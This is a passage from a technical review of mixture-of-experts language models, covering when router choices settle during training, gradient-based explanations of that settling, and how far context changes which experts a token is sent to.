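The two main studies disagree about whether the top-scoring expert settles faster than larger sets of experts. In OLMoE, it settles more slowly than the set of eight. In FLAME-MoE, saturation is higher for smaller k, so the top expert matches the final checkpoint more often than the larger sets do.

Chance could explain a small part of OLMoE's gap between the top expert and the top eight. After correcting for chance, a raw score of 55% for the top expert is equivalent to 60% for the top eight. The same correction increases the disagreement with FLAME-MoE, because FLAME-MoE's top expert has both the higher score and the lower chance level.

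The two measures also respond differently to small changes. If a token's first and second experts trade places, its top-1 score drops from 100% to 0%, while its top-8 score stays the same. If the eighth and ninth experts trade places instead, the top-8 score drops by only 12.5 points and the top-1 score doesn't change. OLMoE's result is consistent with frequent reordering within a fairly stable set of experts. FLAME-MoE's result suggests that the leading expert is usually well ahead of the second, and that most changes happen among the lower-ranked experts.

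Both could be true of the same model at different time scales. Experts nearly tied at the cutoff can swap places within a few hundred steps, whereas a clearly top-ranked expert may take a very long time to lose its position. A run of 23 billion tokens would then show mostly changes at the cutoff, while a run of 5 trillion would be long enough for many top-ranked experts to be overtaken. This is a guess, and differences in architecture, such as FLAME-MoE's shared experts, could also be responsible.

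OLMoE's public checkpoints would allow a direct test. If the length of the run explains the disagreement, the top expert should be the more stable measure between checkpoints 5,000 steps apart but the less stable one between checkpoints a million steps apart.

The answer affects which part of a routing trace an auditor can reuse. A method that tracks only the top expert needs that expert to keep its rank, and OLMoE suggests that rank is less stable than set membership over a long training run. Rank changes within a set don't affect methods that use only expert sets.

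### What happens in larger models

The largest model in these comparisons has 10.3 billion total parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems. The best hint of how size affects settling comes from FLAME-MoE, where Kang and colleagues found that larger models settled more slowly, especially in the early layers. In the largest model, the top-expert saturation of layer 2 started notably lower than in smaller models, and more of the shallow layers lagged.

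Kang and colleagues suggest that larger models keep more room to refine their routing. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the number of training tokens also rises, from 4.4 billion for the smallest model to 23.1 billion for the largest. At the same percentage of training, a larger model's checkpoint is further from the final one in tokens, which would lower its saturation even if routing changed at the same speed. But the larger model has also seen more tokens by then, which should raise its saturation. Training models of different sizes on the same number of tokens would separate the effect of size from that of training length.

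If the trend continues, early layers in models with hundreds of billions of parameters would settle later than the figures above suggest. Outsiders can't check this for most frontier-scale models, because their developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints. Instella-MoE has public checkpoints, but with 16 billion parameters it would extend the range of model sizes only a little.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's software for training much larger models, with configurations from 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion total parameters. Its checkpoints don't depend on how the model was divided among processors, so a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines. The report is mainly about speed and memory, but long runs with this software could supply the checkpoints needed to study when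 routers settle at this scale.

Tao and colleagues also describe a failure they call Token Gerrymandering, in which the router learns to lower the load-balancing penalty while the actual imbalance between experts grows. They illustrate it with a calculation and one training run restarted from a checkpoint. When this happens, routing could shift in ways that the curves from OLMoE and FLAME-MoE would not predict.

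The other large gap in the evidence is the first 1,000 steps of training, when routing seems to change fastest. Among these studies, only Jha and colleagues measure routing step by step during this period, and their models are small. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at step 5,000, so studying this period in a model of its size would require a new training run with frequent early checkpoints.

The checkpoints needed to study routing later in training already exist. OLMoE has more than 200 public checkpoints, and Muennighoff and colleagues compared four of them with the final one. Comparing the rest would show whether saturation rises smoothly or in jumps, and whether changes in the training data or learning rate disturb it.

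Another limitation is that the figures for OLMoE and for the models of Jha and colleagues come from tests on web pages. They don't show when routing settles for mathematical arguments or computer code, where an auditor would most want to follow a model's reasoning. It would be simple to run the same checkpoints on such text, and the settling times could be quite different if the router learns to handle rarer material later.

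## Why does routing settle early?

The main explanation is a feedback loop. When an expert's output helps with a token, training raises that expert's score for the token and adapts the expert to it, so the router is more likely to choose the same expert next time. The mathematics of a single update and some measurements in OLMoE and other models support this explanation. But the evidence that the loop causes early settling is still indirect, and the loop alone doesn't explain why the first layer lags behind the others.

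### The cost of an unfamiliar expert

Xue and colleagues suggested a simple version of this idea for OpenMoE. They reasoned that once a token usually goes to one expert, sending it to an expert that hasn't learned to handle it would raise the loss, the prediction error that training minimises, so training would push the token back to its usual expert. They inferred this from routing that barely changed between checkpoints, but did not test it.

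In *Grouter*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the router's choices with random ones at several points in training and measured the effect on the loss. Doing so after 1,000 steps caused little disruption, but doing so later caused sharp rises in the loss and severe instability.

Routing tokens to unfamiliar experts therefore harms performance, but only once the experts have specialised. This can explain why settled routing stays in place. It explains less well how routing initially settles, because at that stage sending a token to the wrong expert does little harm.

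### How a router and its expert grow alike

Ahrac and colleagues give a more detailed explanation based on gradients. A weight's gradient measures how much the loss would rise if the weight increased, and training moves each weight in the direction opposite its gradient to reduce the loss.

If rᵢ is expert i's row in the router's table W, the expert's score for hidden state x is zᵢ = rᵢ · x. The chain rule then gives

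∂L/∂rᵢ = (∂L/∂gᵢ) (∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ) x = γᵢ x

where L is the loss and gᵢ the gate weight. The two factors in brackets multiply to a single number, γᵢ, so the router row can only move along the line of x.

The expert also begins by multiplying x by rows of weights. Each row u produces u · x, and its gradient is δx, where δ is a single number. This number differs from the router's multiplier and can have the opposite sign, but both updates lie along the same hidden state. Over many tokens, the router row and the expert's input rows become weighted sums of the same hidden states. A new token that resembles those states should get a high score from the router and a strong response from the expert.

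For example, suppose a layer has two experts, k = 1, and a sigmoid gate, g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The hidden state is x = (2, 1), and the router rows are r₁ = (0.3, 0.1) and r₂ = (0.2, 0.2). The scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the token goes to expert 1 with a gate weight of 0.668.

Suppose expert 1's output lowers the loss, with ∂L/∂g = −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.668 × 0.332 = 0.222, so r₁ moves by 0.1 × 0.222 × (2, 1), to (0.344, 0.122). Expert 2 was not used, so r₂ stays the same. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.10 to 0.21.

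Suppose one of the expert's input rows is u = (0.1, 0.3), whose response to x is 0.5. If δ = −0.2, the row moves to (0.14, 0.32) and its response rises to 0.6.

The update also affects tokens that the router didn't process in this step:

| Hidden state | Scores before | Expert before | Scores after | Expert after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the token itself | 0.70, 0.60 | 1 | 0.81, 0.60 | 1 |
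| (1, 1.5), a similar token | 0.45, 0.50 | 2 | 0.53, 0.50 | 1 |
| (−1, 2), a token at right angles | −0.10, 0.20 | 2 | −0.10, 0.20 | 2 |

An update that strengthened one token's route also changed the route of a similar token. Updates like this group similar tokens under the same expert, which is also why routing changes so much while the groups are still forming.

If expert 1's output had raised the loss instead, with ∂L/∂g = +1, its score would have fallen to 0.59 and the token would have gone to expert 2 next time. Xue and colleagues describe this push, which changes the routing here because the two scores were close. After five helpful updates of the same kind, expert 1's score is 1.21. One harmful update then lowers it only to 1.12, still well above expert 2's 0.60, so the token stays with expert 1.

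Dai and colleagues described part of this mechanism in 2022. Their StableMoE models use a sigmoid gate like the one above, and they note that training raises the gate weight of a helpful expert, which draws similar tokens to it. Ahrac and colleagues also describe how the expert itself is updated.

But the loop can't start at the first step. If it did, it would reinforce the untrained router's random preferences and they would persist, yet Jha and colleagues found no trace of them after 200 steps. Hidden states probably change so fast at the start that what the router has learned soon applies only to states that no longer occur.

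### Do unselected experts really get no gradient?

In the example, r₂ did not change because expert 2 was not selected. Ahrac and colleagues rely on unselected experts' router rows staying unchanged when they argue that each row accumulates only its own expert's tokens. Whether those rows stay unchanged depends on how a model computes its gate weights.

In Qwen3, the scores of unselected experts get no gradient from the prediction loss. The model rescales the selected experts' shares to add up to 1, so the unselected scores cancel out of the formula and have no effect on the output. Ahrac and colleagues assume a gate of this kind in their main text, although their appendix defines the gate as a softmax over all experts.

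OLMoE uses the softmax shares unchanged, and every expert's score enters the denominator of every share. For a selected expert i and an unselected expert j with shares pᵢ and pⱼ,

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢ pⱼ

This is not zero, so the condition fails in OLMoE. The feedback loop still occurs. When the selected expert helps, training lowers the scores of the others, which widens the gap further. With softmax shares in the example, expert 1's score would rise by 0.125 and expert 2's would fall by 0.125, so the gap would grow to 0.35 instead of 0.21.

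With 64 experts, the effect on each unselected expert is small. If the selected expert has a share of 0.05 and an unselected one has 0.01, the selected expert's score changes about 95 times as much as the unselected one's.

The auxiliary load-balancing loss is a larger exception, because it sends a gradient along x to every router row for every token. OLMoE also uses the z-loss, a penalty on large router scores, which reaches every row too. So each of OLMoE's router rows gets some signal from all tokens, in addition to what it learns from the tokens routed to its expert.

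AdamW, the usual optimizer, is a further complication because it rescales each coordinate of an update separately, so the step no longer points exactly along x. It also keeps moving weights when their current gradient is zero. Ahrac and colleagues therefore say that the shared history makes alignment likely under AdamW but doesn't guarantee it.

### What trained models show

To test the account, Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia article titles through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the last token of each title, they compared each selected expert's router score with the strength of its response. Higher scores were associated with stronger responses in all three models.

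Comparing selected and unselected experts gave a less uniform result. Experts in these models have two sets of input weights, called gate and up (this "gate" is unrelated to the gate weight g). In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones through both sets in all 16 layers. In Qwen3, this held for the gate weights in all 48 layers but for the up weights in only 13. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the up weights showed a clear difference and the gate weights showed almost none. The coupling is therefore clearest in OLMoE, which provides most of the evidence on early settling, and it may be weaker in other models.

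The timing only partly supports this explanation. At OLMoE's first public checkpoint, after 5,000 steps, scores and responses were already correlated. The correlation for the gate weights rose until step 20,000, while the correlation for the up weights was already near its peak at that first checkpoint. Both then declined but stayed positive through step 1.22 million. A model that Ahrac and colleagues trained without the auxiliary loss showed a similar early rise and partial decline.

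The feedback loop predicts an early rise in the correlation. But OLMoE's routing kept settling slowly while the correlation fell, so growing alignment between routers and experts can't have caused the later settling. Smaller weight updates or more stable hidden states may have caused it instead.

Ahrac and colleagues also checked whether experts use the information in the router's direction. They removed the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input, one OLMoE layer at a time, and kept the expert sets and gate weights unchanged. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights and orthogonal to the router row.

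In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. In the remaining layer, removing it lowered the loss slightly. In 14 layers, the router direction was among the five most damaging of the 33 directions to remove, but it was the most damaging in only one layer. Experts depend on the direction that attracts their tokens, but often depend more on some other direction. The experiment used a finished model, so it doesn't show that this dependence made the routing settle.

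### Similar router rows can still make distinct choices

The auxiliary loss makes the router rows more similar to each other. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the auxiliary loss and the other with adjustable biases. They measured the cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles. In the three layers they examined, it averaged 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases. Averaged across these layers, the similarity was nearly three times as high with the auxiliary loss, but that model also had the z-loss, which may account for some of the difference.

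Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss breaks the coupling. This may matter less for when routing settles than it seems. The rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions. Both pairs divide tokens in the same way, because the shared 3 adds the same amount to both scores. The choice of experts depends on the difference between the rows. OLMoE's routing settled early despite its auxiliary loss, so the loss evidently leaves enough of that difference.

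### Routers with no learned weights

If a router row mostly sums up the tokens its expert has received, a plain average of those tokens should do nearly the same job. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router, based on K-means clustering. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received. The router sends each token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's hidden state, after applying an adjustable bias to balance the load.

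This version was trained on 50 billion tokens, as were the versions with learned routers. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, and the average overload of the busiest expert in each layer.

| Router | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on C4 | Busiest expert's load above an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, auxiliary loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 52.6% |
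| Learned, adjustable bias | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| K-means, adjustable bias | 15.40 | 21.01 | 3.7% |

The K-means router comes within 2.6% of the best learned router on training text. The extra error is larger than average on rare words and on tokens whose scores are nearly tied at the cutoff. Averaging therefore reproduces much of what a router learns, but a learned router handles unusual cases better. The comparison measures only prediction and load, so it doesn't show whether the K-means choices settle as early as learned ones.

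Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, went further and used routers that don't track past tokens. One takes its scores from a few coordinates of the hidden state. Another multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of random numbers. In small models with eight experts per layer, two of them selected, the fixed random table scored 38.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a text, and the learned router scored 38.5%. Drawing new random scores every time gave 32.8%, slightly worse than a model without experts.

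Routing therefore has to depend on the token, but the router doesn't have to learn. With a frozen table, the rest of the model learns to produce hidden states that the table divides usefully. Any change in routing during training then comes from the hidden states, and the routing settles when they do. Much of the settling in ordinary models may also come from the hidden states, but the router changes too in those models, and measuring saturation doesn't separate the two effects.

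### What happens when developers fix the routing

Another way to study settling is to freeze routing and see whether the model performs worse. Xue and colleagues proposed removing the trainable router after warmup because OpenMoE's routing hardly changed. Dai and colleagues had already tried something similar in StableMoE.

Dai and colleagues started from BASE layers, a design that sends each token to one expert and balances the load by solving an assignment problem over many tokens at once. In BASE layers, 29.1% of tokens still changed experts after half of training, and 15.4% did after 80% of it. Dai and colleagues argue that these changes waste training, because a token is used to train several experts but the finished model uses only one of them for it.

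StableMoE learns its routing during the first 10% of training, while a small separate router learns to imitate its choices from the token's identity alone. The small router is then frozen and routes tokens for the remaining 90%. Perplexity was 19.28 with this frozen stage, compared with 19.48 when StableMoE's original router was trained throughout. Adding the same frozen stage to BASE layers lowered perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41.

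More time to learn the routing didn't help. Perplexity was 19.28 when the learning stage took 10% of training, 19.34 at 25% and 19.41 at 50%. In these models, the routing was good enough after 10% of training that keeping it fixed helped more than improving it further. The models had experts at only one point in the network and sent each token to one expert, so the result may not carry over to OLMoE.

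*Grouter* fixes the routing from the first step. Xu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter network to imitate the router in the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. After a brief adjustment for load balance, they froze the network and used its choices in every layer of new models. A 550-million-parameter model matched its baseline's loss with 23.3% of the training data. A 3-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.76 after 50 billion tokens, compared with 2.74 with a learned router.

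These gains are surprisingly large. The second is a drop in perplexity from 15.5 to 5.8, while the average score on six benchmarks rose by only 2.8 points. The frozen network reads the whole sequence, including tokens the model has yet to predict, so its choices could reveal information about those tokens.

Two facts suggest that any such leak is small. The frozen network learned from a router that had access only to earlier tokens. A version with the decoder design, in which a token normally can't use information from later ones, did almost as well after 10 billion tokens, with a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.32. But that comparison included no learned router, and the reported advantage grows during training. A full-length run with the decoder version would show how much of the gain is real.

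The source of the fixed routing also matters. When Xu and colleagues copied the routing of a small model they had trained themselves, the new model only matched its baseline. A fixed router can therefore work well without giving a large advantage. The strongest results come from routing that a much larger model had finished learning.

Xu and colleagues also propose a less favourable reason why ordinary routers settle. If an expert receives very different tokens, their gradients can point in opposite directions and cancel. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sum to zero, although each token alone would change the expert. The expert then stops improving and the router stops changing, even though better routing exists. As evidence, they report larger total gradients with the frozen router than with learned ones. But the total gradient is also zero at a good solution, where the loss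 can't fall any further locally, so small gradients don't show whether a router has settled on a good division of tokens or a poor one.

### Why is the first layer slow?

The gradient formula suggests two possible reasons why OLMoE's first layer settles late. If hidden states are too similar, an update for one token changes the scores of nearly all the others. If the experts' outputs barely affect the loss, γ is close to zero and the router gets little guidance about which expert to choose.

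Several results support the idea that hidden states are too alike. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that an untrained router spreads varied hidden states across the experts but sends nearly identical ones to the same few. In the models of Mohamud and colleagues, which had no load balancing, the first two layers used little more than two of their eight experts, whether or not the router was learned. The researchers suggest that hidden states this early in the network aren't yet different enough to support finer choices.

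Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, tested a related cause directly. If c is the average hidden state in a batch, each score splits into two parts:

rᵢ · x = rᵢ · c + rᵢ · (x − c)

The first part is the same for every token. When it is large, all tokens prefer the same experts. In small models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates are about equally strong in all directions, hidden states entering the first layer with experts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4. Soon after warmup, the busiest expert received about four times its equal share. Subtracting c from the router's input reduced this to 1.11–1.16 times and barely changed the loss.

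This explains an overloaded first layer better than it explains why OLMoE's first layer settles slowly. OLMoE trained with AdamW, and in Hernanz's AdamW runs the similarity was only 0.07 and the overload was slight. Unlike OLMoE, those models also had an ordinary dense layer below the first expert layer. The first expert layer can still be overloaded in larger models trained with AdamW. According to Hernanz's survey of other reports, the busiest expert in that layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, trained with AdamW, received 4.8 times its share early on and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the figure stayed near 1.2.

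The evidence for weak experts comes from a blog post by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), who trained a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts per layer. In the lower layers, the experts' weights shrank, in some cases to a tenth of their initial size or less. Switching off all the routed experts in an affected layer hardly changed the model's quality, yet the usual measures of loss and load balance looked healthy. A router in such a layer has almost nothing to learn from, because every choice leads to nearly the same prediction.

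Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the first few thousand steps. If the later layers learn to do without the experts in the early layers during that period, those experts get little training signal and rarely recover. In a 180-billion-parameter model, they prevented the collapse and improved load balance by making the first layer with experts predict the next token by itself for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. Keeping the weights large by other means, such as Muon, did not make the experts useful. Their models activate only about 1% of the experts for each token, compared with 12.5% in OLMoE, so early experts may be far weaker in their models than in OLMoE.

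The direction-removal test of Ahrac and colleagues offers a hint about OLMoE itself. Removing the router direction in the first layer raised the loss by only 0.001, the 11th-largest increase among the 33 directions. Removing the median control direction did about as much damage there as in most of the next nine layers. So the first layer's experts seem to affect the output, but the router's direction has less to do with what they compute. This fits a weak feedback loop in that layer better than it fits dead experts.

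Xu and colleagues take the opposite view, calling the first layer's routing the most stable because small deviations grow as they pass through later layers. They copied the first layer's router for this reason. The disagreement may come partly from different measures, since they compare neighbouring checkpoints, which can hide the slow drift that saturation reveals.

Researchers could test both explanations on OLMoE's public checkpoints. If similar hidden states make the first layer settle slowly, those states should become less similar as its routing settles. If weak experts are the cause, switching them off should hurt performance only a little at early checkpoints and more at later ones.

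## Does the same token go to the same experts in every context?

A token usually goes to some of the same experts wherever it appears, but the surrounding text influences which others process it. Early work on OpenMoE concluded that context hardly affects routing. Later experiments compared the same word in different sentences and found that context does affect routing, but in large models a change in the word's meaning alters only a small part of the expert set.

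### OpenMoE's claim

Xue and colleagues tested what OpenMoE's experts specialise in by counting which kinds of text each expert received. Books, code and web pages went to much the same mix of experts, and the mix also varied little among four programming languages. It varied more among natural languages. For example, Chinese text went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean text went more often to expert 14.

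Xue and colleagues saw the clearest pattern in individual tokens. They plotted a few, and each went mostly to a handful of the 32 experts, whatever word it was part of. For example, "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another". They concluded that the router chooses experts by token identity, not meaning, and called this context-independent specialisation.

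Token preferences also explained some of the other patterns. Expert 21 received much of the code and mathematics, and its most frequent tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. Expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would".

The paper's introduction says a token is more likely to go to a certain expert regardless of context, while a later section says it always goes to the same one. The plots show only totals, so they can't support the stronger claim.

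The difference matters for a proposal by Xue and colleagues to compute the feed-forward stage directly from the layer's input, in parallel with attention. The router would then no longer receive what the current layer's attention adds. That would do no harm if routing ignored context, but it could make routing worse if context matters.

### What pooled counts leave out

Totals can hide the effect of context. Suppose 90% of the occurrences of "bank" in a collection of texts are about money and go to expert 1, while the other 10% are about rivers and go to expert 2. The plot would show 90% for expert 1, which looks like a strong preference that ignores context, even though context decides every choice.

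The tokens "ed" and "an" are also weak test cases because they have little meaning for context to change. Xue and colleagues plotted how unevenly other tokens were distributed across experts, but this measure pools contexts in the same way.

By default, the plots also cover only one layer, the third of those that have experts. Hayashi and colleagues criticise the lack of a rigorous layer-by-layer analysis. In their own tests on generated code, token identity dominated routing in the first layers but not in the middle ones.

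Another OpenMoE result fits poorly with the claim. Xue and colleagues found that routing also varied with a token's position in the text, with neighbouring positions favouring similar experts. OpenMoE encodes position inside its attention stage, so position, like context, can reach the router only through attention. The pattern could also arise because different tokens tend to occur at different positions, and the pooled counts can't rule this out.

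OLMoE's pooled counts are more detailed and show how much preferences vary between words. In layer 7, Muennighoff and colleagues found that expert 37 was the top expert for every occurrence of "Sunday" and "Christmas" in their sample. Expert 3 was the top expert for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" but only 62% of those of "dad". For "So", expert 23 had a share of 46%.

A share of 100% shows that context never changed the top expert in that sample. A share of 62% leaves the question open, because the other 38% could come from particular contexts or from near-ties between experts. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) cites OLMoE and OpenMoE as evidence that tokens often go to the same expert regardless of context, but for most words these counts show only how often a token goes to an expert.

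### Word pairs in encoders and decoders

A better test keeps the word the same and changes its context. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) took a step toward this with Switch Transformers, an older family of models that send each token to one expert. These models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each with its own stack of layers.

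Arnold and colleagues' main test used pairs of words whose similarity in meaning people had rated. For each pair, they measured how similar the router's probabilities across all experts were for the two words, and correlated this with the human ratings. They did this once with the words alone and once with the words in their sentences. If the router uses context, the correlation should be higher with the sentences.

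| Experts per layer | Encoder, words alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, words alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

In the encoder, context raised the correlation in all five models. The decoder's average barely changed, but the correlation rose clearly in the models with 64 and 128 experts and halved in the one with 32. Since there is only one model of each size, the drop at 32 could be a quirk of that model. Without it, the decoder's average would rise from 0.19 to 0.25.

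The encoder may respond more to context because it attends to words on both sides, while a decoder attends only to earlier ones. OLMoE and most current language models also attend only to earlier words, but they use a single stack to process the input and generate the output, so neither half of a Switch Transformer closely matches them. Arnold and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such models.

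A more basic limitation is that only 8% of the word pairs use the same word twice, so the correlations mostly show whether the routing of different words reflects their meanings.

For this reason, Arnold and colleagues also used Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. Routing was more similar when the senses matched. The difference was consistent across the encoder's layers and much smaller in the decoder. However, the two groups overlapped, and some words were routed similarly despite having different senses.

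### Word senses in large models

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran about 1,000 Word-in-Context pairs through six much larger models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models. One example pair contrasts carrying camping gear with sound that carries over water.

Each prompt asked the model to define the word as used in the sentence. It ended with the start of an answer that repeated the word, so the definition would come next. Olson and colleagues counted how many experts the two prompts shared in each layer, and corrected for chance with the formula used above for saturation.

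Overlap was higher for matching senses in all six models (p < 0.001 in each), but the gap was small, at most about 0.06. A gap of 0.06 would be less than half an expert per layer in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, and about a tenth of an expert in Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8. With 1,000 pairs, a difference this small can easily be statistically significant.

The gap measures only the effect of word sense, which is one part of context dependence. Pairs with the same sense also come from two different sentences, and their routing differed too. In the DeepSeek models, overlap was roughly between 0.4 and 0.8 in most layers for both kinds of pairs. So a different sentence changed many of the experts even when the word kept its meaning, and a different meaning changed slightly more. Some of these changes could come from pairs that use different forms of a word, such as "carry" and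 "carries", which are different tokens.

The figure of 0.06 may not apply to ordinary text, because the prompts are unusual in two ways. Both end with the same phrase before the word, so its immediate context is nearly identical, which probably makes the overlap higher than in ordinary text. But they also ask for a definition, which makes the word's sense unusually important and could widen the gap.

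Olson and colleagues also kept the sentence the same and changed one word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or with "notable", which changes it. All six models had significantly higher expert overlap when the meaning stayed the same. This shows that tokens with similar meanings tend to share experts. It is weaker evidence about context, since "glorious" and "splendid" are similar even without a sentence around them.

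*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examined which neurons inside the experts matter most for different kinds of text. Two texts from the same domain shared more of these neurons than texts from different domains. When the comparison included only vocabulary items found in all 18 groups of texts, 74% to 91% of this gap remained, so differences in vocabulary explain at most about a quarter of it. The result concerns neurons, so it doesn't directly measure how much the routers' choices change.

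### "Bank", "apple" and the end of an answer

The same token can go to different experts in different contexts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested a model on the word "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central". The model selects experts three times in a row within a layer, and the Jaccard similarity between the expert sets for the two contexts was 14.3% at the first and second selections and 33.3% at the third.

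The model selects four experts each time, so these values correspond to one, one and two shared experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the first result as 86% different experts, though three of the four experts, or 75%, were replaced. The shared experts seemed to handle grammar, such as articles and other function words.

This result comes from a single word in a model with about 80 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text. The model's router is also unusual. It compares the directions of tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and chooses among 1,024 tiny experts, each of which reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction. With so many alternatives, a small change in the hidden state could change several of the chosen experts.

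Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the routing follows meaning, but their example also lacks a control pair of sentences in which "bank" has the same meaning. "The central bank" and "a large bank" might share just as few experts. This is a real possibility because most of the change in the DeepSeek results had nothing to do with word sense.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) did a similar test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with "apple" in an everyday context and a programming one. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result.

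They suggest that OpenMoE's routing seemed independent of context because the model had too little training, but the evidence for this is thin. OLMoE trained on almost five times as many tokens and still has strong token preferences, and in FLAME-MoE the preferences that Kang and colleagues traced grew stronger during training. Counts pooled across contexts could have hidden context dependence in OpenMoE however long it trained.

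Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, had models solve each problem many times and compared the routing at moments when the model was about to write the same token. For the marker that ends a Qwen model's answer, they compared routing records across ten mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the records most similar to a given one came from a different problem. At the point where gpt-oss begins its final answer, fewer than 1% came from a different setting of reasoning effort.

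Here the fixed token is the one the model is about to write, but the router processes the token before it, which may differ between answers. This matters less for gpt-oss because its marker has three parts. When the model writes the second or third part, the router processes the part before it, so the input token is fixed too.

Routing records from two problems could share nearly all their experts and still form separate groups if the few differences were consistent, so the low percentages don't mean that most experts changed. The comparison also uses gate weights, so some of the separation may come from the same experts getting different weights.

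### Models built from copies

Xue and colleagues also found strong token preferences like OpenMoE's in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. They suggest Mixtral differs because it was probably upcycled, meaning that its developers built the experts by copying layers of Mistral 7B, an ordinary model they had already trained.

Copying might weaken token preferences for two reasons. The experts start out nearly identical, so at first it makes little difference which one processes a token. The copied model has also already learned to represent meaning, so the router can use context from the beginning. A router trained from scratch starts with hidden states that contain little except token identity.

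Xue and colleagues see routing by token identity as a flaw and propose upcycling to fix it. A developer would train an ordinary model on about 20% of the data, copy its layers into experts, and train the resulting model on the remaining 80%.

Muennighoff and colleagues found the same contrast between OLMoE, which they trained from scratch, and Mixtral. OLMoE's experts specialized more in particular vocabulary items and subject areas, whereas Mixtral's experts received nearly equal shares of every kind of text. They too suspect upcycling is the cause, as do Wang and colleagues. But Mixtral has only 8 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE, and this could matter as much as how the experts were initialized.

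Antoine and colleagues compared six models and showed how the number of experts affects such contrasts. For each part of speech, such as nouns or verbs, they calculated the share of tokens that went to its most-used experts. This share was 50% in Mixtral, 25 points above an even spread, and 49% in OLMoE, 36 points above an even spread.

Mixtral would already score 25% if it spread tokens evenly across its experts, which leaves less room for a higher score. Correcting for this gives Mixtral 34% and OLMoE 42%, and shrinks the gap from 11 points to 8. Qwen1.5-MoE, which is also upcycled, comes to 34%, and the other three models range from 36% to 41%. The two upcycled models have the lowest values, as the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are modest. Training two models that differ only in whether their experts began as copies would isolate the effect.

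Weak token preferences also don't prove that routing depends on context. If several experts are nearly tied for a token, trivial differences will spread it across them. In Olson and colleagues' word-sense test, Mixtral's expert overlap was about 0.7 or higher, even between different senses of a word. This suggests that Mixtral's routing depends more on the immediate wording, which the two prompts shared, than on the word's meaning.

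### How a strong preference and context dependence can coexist

A token's hidden state x can be split into t, its average over all occurrences of that token, and c, the difference that a particular context makes. The score of expert i then also has two parts:

zᵢ = rᵢ · t + rᵢ · c

where rᵢ is again the expert's router row. The first part is the same in every context and creates the token's preferences. The second part changes the expert set only if it is large enough to reverse the order of two experts at the cutoff.

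Suppose a router selects two of four experts. For the token "bank", the first part of the score is 3.0 for expert 1, 1.1 for expert 2, 1.0 for expert 3 and 0.4 for expert 4. A sentence about money adds 0.3 to expert 2 and subtracts 0.2 from expert 3, so the router selects experts 1 and 2. A sentence about a river subtracts 0.2 from expert 2 and adds 0.4 to expert 3, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. Expert 1 is selected in both contexts because its score is so far ahead of the others.

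The same argument limits how far routing can shift. The scores of two occurrences with hidden states x and x′ satisfy

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖W‖ is the most by which the router's table can stretch a difference. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this limit. In five models, they found that similar hidden states got similar scores, while very different hidden states sometimes did too. Near-ties at the cutoff can still lead to different expert sets.

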